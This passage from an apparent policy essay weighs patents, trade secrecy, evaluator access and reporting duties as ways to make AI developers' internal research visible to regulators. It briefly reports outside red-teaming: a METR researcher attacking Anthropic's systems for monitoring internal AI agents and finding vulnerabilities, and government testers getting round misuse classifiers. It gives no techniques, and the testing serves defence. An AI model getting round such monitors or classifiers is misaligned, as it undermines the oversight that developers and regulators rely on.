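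Neither state receives the underlying test results or has an independent way to check the summaries. Kwon and Casper also point out that internal systems change constantly. A company could assess a system in January and then give it new data and tools every day in February. By March the system might be far more capable, even though no single change seemed large enough to report.

Kwon and Casper examine a federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from developers of advanced AI. It would also forbid noncompliant developers from deploying their models, but it counts a model as deployed only when the company gives outsiders access to it.

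The ban would therefore have no effect on a model that stays internal. A company could use a highly capable model for years without handing over anything, and the government might learn of the model only from a whistleblower or when the company released it.

In all these systems, trade secrecy mainly limits what the public learns. Regulators know little about internal deployment because the law doesn't require companies to report much. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see live monitoring data. They also describe a circular problem, in which a regulator may have the power to demand detailed information about a model but must already know the model exists to ask for it.

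### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer about the models they use for important internal tasks. They include models that the company has also released, since a publicly available model can still do risky work inside the company. Four questions have priority because the answers would be useful and cost companies little:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
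2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the process of training its most advanced models does a human expert review, and how?

The full list also covers how long AI systems work without human direction, how much computing power internal models use, and who has access to those models. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of AI changed significantly. They would publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators or evaluators in confidence.

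None of the four priority questions is about a particular invention, so patents would not answer them even if every AI-generated invention were patentable. Most of the answers would also reveal little that a competitor could copy. For example, a company could state that experts review 60% of changes to its training process without describing the changes.

Almost all of Field and colleagues' interviewees supported more transparency, though they disagreed about whether governments should set fixed limits on automated AI research. Their suggestions included requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

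Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that never tests its safeguards has no bad results to report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check its report. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written statement could later be used against them. This seems optimistic, because a false statement about an internal system can hurt the company only if someone finds out what the system was doing. That is most likely if an outsider or a whistleblower has seen it.

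### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check some of these claims without publishing a company's secrets. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. These tests mostly inform decisions about release, so they reveal less about what happens to a model that stays inside the company.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the unedited reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR stated that, apart from any exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore tell whether important information was missing, even though they could not see it.

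METR used a similar method when it reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from automated R&D. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also promised to publish another review if changes in Anthropic's updated public report affected METR's opinion. This makes it harder for a company to show an evaluator one document and the public a very different one.

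Outside testing has already exposed problems that a patent would not have revealed. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, examine unpublished versions of the classifiers that help block misuse of their models. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

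Even a narrow redaction can remove the information readers most need. In its review of Anthropic's assessment, METR tries to mark the conclusions that draw on unpublished evidence, so readers know where they must rely on METR's word. Readers still cannot tell whether a company withheld the evidence for safety or for commercial reasons.

The evaluators also depend on the companies' cooperation, because they have no legal right to enter and cannot order a company to stop a dangerous experiment. A government inspector at a nuclear plant can report to an authority with power over the plant, but METR can mainly publish what it is allowed to and hope that someone acts on it. A developer that wanted to hide a serious problem would be the least likely to invite evaluators in.

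### How much the human-inventor rule adds

For AI research, the human-inventor rule probably makes very little difference to oversight. Companies keep models and training methods secret to stay ahead of competitors, and most would do so even if they could patent everything their AI systems invented. Regulators mainly lack access, test results and information about how companies use their systems, and patents would provide none of these.

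Patent applications would also be published too late to give early warning. If the best internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, the public will have had equally capable models for about 16 months by the time an application is published, 18 months after filing. A longer lead would make internal research more worrying, but an application would give early warning only if a company kept a model internal for more than 18 months and still chose to file.

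The rule's indirect effects are more plausible. Companies that cannot patent their AI systems' inventions may classify more information as trade secrets, require more confidentiality agreements and demand more redactions from evaluators. But a few more secrets would probably not change how a leading AI developer treats outsiders, because it already has many to protect.

The claim that denying patents pushes research into secrecy is more plausible for weapons-related research outside the large AI companies. A chemicals firm that uses someone else's AI model does not have to report to California or New York as an AI developer, and AI evaluators are unlikely to examine its research. A patent application for a dangerous process invented by the firm's AI system would at least reach a government office that can impose a secrecy order, but if the firm cannot patent the process, it may tell nobody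 about it.

This situation is probably uncommon, because the firm could often name a chemist as the inventor and file anyway. The benefit to oversight would come from the confidential filing rather than from publishing the process, which could make the danger worse.

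## Policy options and the case for each

Legislators could respond to the secrecy argument by allowing full or weaker patents on AI-generated inventions. They could also keep the human-inventor rule and pay companies to publish, weaken trade secret protection, or require companies to report on their research. The options differ in how they affect the incentive to keep secrets, what they reveal and to whom, and what they cost.

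| Option | Incentive to keep secrets | What it reveals, and to whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow full patents | Falls for inventions that are neither easy nor impossible to hide | The invention, to everyone, usually after 18 months | More patents that block rivals |
| Keep the exclusion | Stays as it is | Whatever owners publish or rivals work out | Some inventions stay hidden or undeveloped |
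| Allow weaker patents | Falls, but by less | The same as full patents | Disputes over royalties and over who conceived what |
| Require applicants to state AI's role | Rises if an honest answer can cost the patent | How many patented inventions came from AI, to everyone | Answers that examiners cannot check |
| Pay for publication | Falls if the payment exceeds the secret's value | The invention, to everyone, at once | Public money |
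| Limit trade secret protection | Legal secrecy becomes less attractive and technical secrecy more so | Little, and mainly to rivals | Less sharing with partners |
| Require direct reports | Hardly changes | Capabilities and risks, mainly to regulators | Paperwork and the risk of leaks |

### Allowing patents on AI-generated inventions

In *AI-Generated Inventions: Implications for the Patent System*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023) imagine an "invention machine" that produces patentable inventions at no cost and ask whether society gains by granting patents on them.

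The usual case for patents is that they encourage people to invent. This case is weak for AI-generated inventions, because a machine will invent without an incentive and each further invention costs almost nothing. Somebody still has to pay to build the machine, but a patent on the machine itself might be enough reward. If the owner could also patent everything the machine produced, the reward might far exceed what was needed.

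They find a better case for patents in commercialisation, the work of turning an invention into a product. Their evidence comes from US government-funded research. Until 1980, the government generally kept the title to the resulting inventions and granted only non-exclusive licences, so a company that paid to develop one could not keep competitors out. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held. Where the government had let companies keep the title, the figure was 25–30%. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed universities to patent federally funded inventions and license them exclusively. Universities then patented more and earned more from licensing.

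This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of exclusive rights, since companies probably kept title to inventions they already meant to use. It also provides no evidence about secrecy, because the unlicensed inventions all had published patents. They went unused even though anyone could read about them. Bayh-Dole therefore supports patents on an AI-designed drug that still needs expensive trials, even if the patent discloses nothing new. The argument is weaker for a company that uses its own inventions, because it may earn enough from them without a patent.

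De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman's remaining argument is that patents help technology transfer, meaning the sale or licensing of an invention to someone who can use it. The owner of a patent can look for buyers, and buyers can also look for the patent. The owner of a secret has to find the buyers itself, and a possible buyer who hears the invention explained may take the idea without paying. About 12–16% of US patents change hands. The three scholars suspect that invention machines would increase this trade, because companies that are good at building the machines may not be good at making drugs or batteries.

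Technology may solve part of this problem without patents. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models a seller and buyer who delegate the deal to AI agents running on tamper-proof hardware. The agents examine the invention and negotiate a payment, and the buyer keeps nothing if the deal fails. In the model, this can eliminate the risk of theft as long as the invention isn't worth more than the hardware can protect. It would make licensing easier but would not disclose the invention to the public.

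The three scholars mention disclosure only in a footnote, where they expect that owners without patents would keep many inventions secret. They add in another footnote that any invention can be kept secret, whether or not it can be patented. They don't think this makes patents useless, and they see no reason why AI-generated inventions should differ. This also limits what changing the law could achieve, because a company could still keep a well-hidden training method secret.

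Some scholars call the whole case for patents on AI-generated inventions "uneasy". Patents restrict competition and access, and nobody has shown that the gains in commercialisation and licensing would outweigh these harms.

Abbott (2023), the lawyer who led Thaler's cases, was much more confident in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Abbott asked Congress to amend the Patent Act so that a patent could never be refused because of how the invention came about. Congress did something similar in 1952, when it provided that the test of obviousness would not depend on whether an invention came from long experiment or a "flash of genius". In Abbott's view, the Federal Circuit has in effect restored the flash of genius requirement by insisting that the flash occur in a human.

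Abbott would name the AI system as the inventor and give the patent to the system's owner. A country could instead treat the user as the inventor or accept applications with no inventor, but naming the system would let the public know how the invention was made and stop people from taking credit for ingenuity they had not shown. Comer (2021) describes the current alternatives as falsely naming a human or keeping the invention a trade secret, and Abbott's proposal would remove the reason for either.

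Abbott says only that exclusion "may force" owners to keep their inventions confidential. The testimony cites a 2019 presentation to WIPO about Siemens, which had been unable to file for patents on AI-generated inventions. Siemens is a rare example of a large company that the rule seems to have affected, but Abbott doesn't say whether it kept the inventions secret. Abbott also warned that the United States would fall behind because major foreign markets would probably allow such patents. Britain's Supreme Court ruled against Thaler six months later, which weakens that warning.

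Allowing these patents might also make less difference than it seems, because a patentable invention must not be obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Abbott argues that once researchers in a field routinely use inventive AI, examiners should ask whether a standard AI system could easily reproduce the invention. To get a patent, an owner might then need an unusually capable system or data that nobody else has. Many AI-generated inventions would fail this test, and those that passed would come disproportionately from companies with the best models. In the very long run, Abbott thinks everything might become obvious to commonly used AI, which would end patents.

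### Keeping the exclusion

Sun (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Inventions* that inventions by autonomous AI systems belong in the public domain. An AI system once took two weeks to identify a possible treatment for motor neuron disease that human scientists had needed two years to find. Sun expects companies that can invent this quickly and patent the results to build patent thickets, sets of overlapping patents that rivals cannot easily work around.

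Patent thickets are hard to clear because removing one patent helps less when others still cover the same technology. Sun cites research by Fabian Gaessler and colleagues in which invalidating a patent led to about 30% more later citations of it on average, but to a smaller increase in fields with many thickets. Sun also worries about patent trolls, which make no products that their targets could countersue over. A troll with an inventive AI system could patent thousands of speculative ideas and wait for somebody to use one.

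De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman also take these dangers seriously. They cite a theoretical model in which a company's larger patent portfolio always reduces its rival's incentive to develop a new product. They also expect patent offices to struggle. When gene sequencing became cheap in the 1990s, the US office estimated that a single examiner would need more than 90 years to process its queued applications on DNA fragments. In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, de Rassenfosse (2026) goes further, arguing that the main problem is how cheaply AI can produce candidate inventions, and that the debate about machine inventors has missed it.

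Sun's case is weakest where it assumes that an unpatented invention enters the public domain. Sun replies that companies would disclose anyway, because the first company to market can win loyal customers and a reputation for leadership. This explains why a company would sell a product, but it can keep the process behind the product secret and extend its lead. Sun's examples of openness, such as Google's free machine-learning software, are tools that become more useful to their owner when others adopt them.

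A rough calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a patented invention leads to 100 later inventions. If removing the patent adds 30%, a published invention without a patent leads to 130. If secrecy removes 35%, in line with the studies of secrecy orders, a hidden one leads to 65. The exclusion would then produce more follow-on invention only if owners publish, or rivals work out, more than about 54% of the excluded inventions. The exact threshold means little, because the two percentages come from different settings and measure citations differently. But the exclusion could plausibly help in fields where products are easy to take apart and do harm in fields where processes are easy to hide.

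Patent offices must also be able to enforce the exclusion if it is to prevent patent thickets. Under present law, a company can build a thicket by naming an employee as the inventor of whatever its AI system produces. To the extent that companies succeed in doing this, the rule causes little secrecy but also brings little benefit.

### Compulsory licences and shorter terms

A legislature could allow patents on AI-generated inventions but make them weaker. *A Compulsory Solution to the Machine Problem* (Merritt, 2023) proposes a new class of patent that anyone may license for a fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory royalty. The owner would publish the invention and earn money from it, but could not use the patent to block a competitor's research. Inventions that a human conceived with AI's help would still get ordinary patents.

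Merritt recognises that the royalty would have to be high enough to compete with secrecy. A flat fee would overpay for trivial inventions and drive owners of valuable ones back to trade secrets. Merritt would therefore let the parties negotiate and go to court only if they failed to agree. This process is slow and favours companies that can afford lawyers.

In the illustrative model, even a small cut in a patent owner's share of an invention's profit can make secrecy more valuable. The owner keeps 70% of the profit, which makes the patent worth $56.7 million, while a secret that lasts ten years on average is worth $50 million. If compulsory licensing cut the owner's share, including royalties, below about 62%, the owner would choose secrecy. If the secret would last only five years on average, the owner would keep the patent until the share fell below about 41%. Under compulsory licensing,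 owners would therefore patent the inventions that are hardest to hide and keep the better-hidden ones secret.

Shorter terms have a similar effect. If the patent lasted ten years from filing instead of 20, and examination still took three of them, it would be worth $34.7 million in the model. The owner of the ten-year secret would still keep it secret, but the owner of the five-year one, worth $33.3 million, would narrowly prefer the patent. A shorter term would also conflict with TRIPS, the main international agreement on intellectual property, which requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing. A country might get round this by creating a new right and not calling it a patent, as the European Union did for databases.

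Any separate regime for AI-generated inventions needs a way to tell which inventions belong in it, and applicants would have good reason to avoid the worse treatment. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman recall that when the US patent office began giving business-method applications a second review in 2000, applicants rewrote their applications so that they would not count as business methods. An applicant facing a compulsory licence could name an employee as the inventor. The three scholars add that lobbying would probably shape the legislation more than economics would. They also see no reason why a company choosing between pharmacologists and an AI system to develop a new vaccine should have to consider which one gets the better patent.

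One proposal would give companies less reason to disguise AI-generated inventions as human ones by offering a weaker patent that is faster to get. A company could ask the patent office to certify that an AI system reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions. The office would then presume that the system's later inventions qualified, grant patents on them quickly and examine a random sample. In exchange, these patents could expire sooner or require the company to license the invention to others. The company could still choose a slower, full patent for any invention. Nobody has yet worked out whether the trade would be good enough to attract companies, and granting many patents with little examination could make patent thickets worse.

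Certifying AI systems that invent, proposed as a way to save examiners' time, could also help with oversight. Officials would need evidence of how reliably a system invents, which an ordinary patent application never contains, and they would have to examine the system again after any major change. However, a company would submit only systems whose output it wanted to patent, so it would have no reason to submit agents it secretly uses to improve its own training methods.

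### Requiring applicants to state AI's role

Abbott disagrees with de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman about how strong the case for these patents is, but all four want applicants to declare how much AI contributed. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman want the declarations so that researchers can count AI-generated inventions and study their effects. Abbott would also use the totals to decide when AI has become the normal way to invent in a field, and so when to raise the standard for non-obviousness.

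Ebrahim (2020), in *Professor Tabrez Ebrahim on Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, gives two more reasons to require fuller disclosure. An AI system's output can pass for human work, and other people may be unable to reproduce an invention that depends on an AI tool whose workings they cannot see. The second reason would justify asking applicants about the tool itself as well as whether they used one. That would reveal more about AI capability, but it would also give applicants a new reason to avoid patents, since the tool may be a more valuable secret than the invention.

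Ebrahim also doubts that examiners could confirm what an applicant says about an invention's origin. Under the current US rule, a duty to declare AI's role would reward lying or push honest applicants into secrecy, so it makes much more sense once the admission carries no penalty. Abbott's plan for the totals would bring back a small penalty, because a field that reported a lot of AI invention would face a higher standard. A single applicant's answer would barely affect that standard, but a large company that files hundreds of applications might consider the effect of its answers.

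A declaration of AI use might be informative only for a time. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a website that requires people to label content they made with AI but can detect only some of those who don't. The rule benefits the website only when AI content is valuable but doesn't yet dominate. The comparison with patents is imperfect, since patients won't value a drug less because AI designed it. Still, once nearly every application in a field declares an AI system, the declaration will no longer distinguish one company from another. A legislature that wants to track the automation of research would need to start collecting declarations before then.

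### Paying for publication

Governments could also reward disclosure without granting exclusive rights. The cheapest way is a registry. Sun describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mauritz Kop for an official mark that certifies an AI-generated invention as public and can carry the developer's name. Companies could quickly see which inventions they were free to use. But being named on a register is worth little, so owners would mainly register inventions they could not have kept secret or did not want.

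Too many publications could also be a problem. A project called All Prior Art uses software to generate and publish ideas in bulk so that nobody can patent them. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman warn that companies could do this across a whole field and close it to patents, which would have unknown effects on investment. They also question whether such documents explain an invention well enough for anyone to make it. A registry that paid for each entry would also encourage mass publication.

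Another option is to pay for results. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adapting advance market commitments, in which governments or charities guarantee a minimum price for a product, such as a vaccine for poor countries, before anyone has developed it. An AI system's treatment for a neglected tropical disease would earn the money only after tests showed it worked. For basic research, they suggest funding discoveries retrospectively, since it is easier to agree on what proved valuable than to predict what will. They admit that nobody has a good measure of a discovery's value, and that laboratories need money for experiments long before the reward arrives.

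In the illustrative model, the government would have to offer about $50 million to persuade a company to disclose the process that would otherwise stay secret for ten years, and it would have to set that reward without knowing what the process was. Rewards are therefore better suited to problems a government can describe in advance, such as a disease without a treatment, than to unknown improvements inside a company's data centre.

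Rewards could also weaken the best argument for patents, that somebody must pay for testing. Abbott expects drug companies may eventually need a period of exclusive sales that starts when regulators approve a drug, regardless of who invented it. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman suggest that if AI made every promising compound known, governments could auction the right to develop each one, as they do with radio frequencies. Each compound would be public from the beginning, and one company would still have a reason to test it. They offer this as speculation about a distant future and have not analysed it in detail.

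### Limiting trade secret protection

All the options so far either make disclosure more attractive or leave its appeal unchanged. A legislature could instead make secrecy less attractive by refusing to protect trade secrets that an AI system created. If an employee took such a secret to a competitor, the owner could not sue for trade secret theft.

Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, considers it unworkable to deny trade secret protection to AI-generated information. Trade secrets aren't registered, so no official examines where they came from, and an owner could easily claim that a human had thought of the idea. Sprankling also doubts that companies would publish valuable information just because the law had stopped protecting it. The usual objection to rights in AI-generated work, that they restrict access to knowledge, is weaker here because a trade secret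 does not stop anyone else from discovering the same thing.

The model supports Sprankling's prediction. If the change doubled the yearly chance of losing a secret from 10% to 20%, the secret's value would fall from $50 million to $33.3 million. The company would still hide it, because publishing it would earn nothing. The company would also have more reason to invest in technical protection, since security measures costing $2 million a year that brought the risk back down to 10% would raise the secret's value to $40 million. It might also tell fewer employees and partners, which would leave fewer people able to warn a regulator.

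The result is different if patents are available. A process with a 5% yearly risk of exposure is worth $66.7 million as a secret and $56.7 million as a patent. If weaker legal protection raised the risk to 10%, the patent would be worth more. Limiting trade secret protection could therefore increase disclosure if AI-generated inventions were also patentable, but on its own it would mostly lead companies to tighten security. Even together, the two changes would do little to increase disclosure of training methods, which companies seldom want to patent.

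Courts may weaken trade secret protection without new legislation. Sprankling expects them to start using what AI systems can find out as the test of whether information is "readily ascertainable". A company that had used AI to create a customer list might then have to show that no publicly available system could produce the same list from a similar prompt. Sprankling advises owners to encrypt more, keep sensitive data off computers where possible and restrict employees' use of public AI systems, measures that are part of the same shift towards technical secrecy.

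A narrower reform could help oversight more. Sprankling would allow employees, lawyers and other people who know a secret to disclose it in limited circumstances where disclosure is necessary to protect human health and safety. Unlike the existing US immunity for whistleblowers, this exception would cover dangers that no law forbids. Ordinary trade secrets would keep their protection, so companies would have little new reason to hide information. Deciding what counts as necessary would be difficult, and an engineer who misjudged the danger could destroy a valuable secret. Limiting the exception to confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk.

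### Direct reporting duties

A duty to report applies whether or not a company wants a patent, and it can require facts that no patent contains. California, New York and the European Union already require some reports, but they require little information about internal research.

Drug companies show that detailed reporting and commercial secrecy can coexist. *AI Governance through Markets* notes that they disclose their clinical trial methods, each drug's regulatory progress, their research spending and the remaining uncertainties, while protecting their formulas. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because drug companies can publish more safely when they have patents on their molecules.

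Companies will object that reporting harms innovation. Technology companies made the same objection to openness about computer security, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), and greater openness since then does not appear to have crippled the industry. This comparison is loose and does not measure the cost of reporting. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* suggests phased disclosure for commercially sensitive details. For example, a regulator might receive the details at once and publish them two years later, when they would be of little use to competitors.

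Reporting duties do almost nothing to address the economic objection to the human-inventor rule. A confidential report on an AI-designed polymer process would not help other chemists improve the process or help its owner find a licensee. Patents are better suited to those purposes, while reports are better suited to overseeing automated AI research.

The main danger is a false report, which regulators could detect more easily if companies declared AI's role in their patent applications. Suppose a company told its regulator that humans still directed nearly all its research, but declared in its patent applications that most of the inventions came from AI systems. The regulator would have a reason to inspect the company's records. This comparison would work only if companies could declare AI's role truthfully without losing their patents, so countries such as the United States would have to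 change their rule that inventors must be human.
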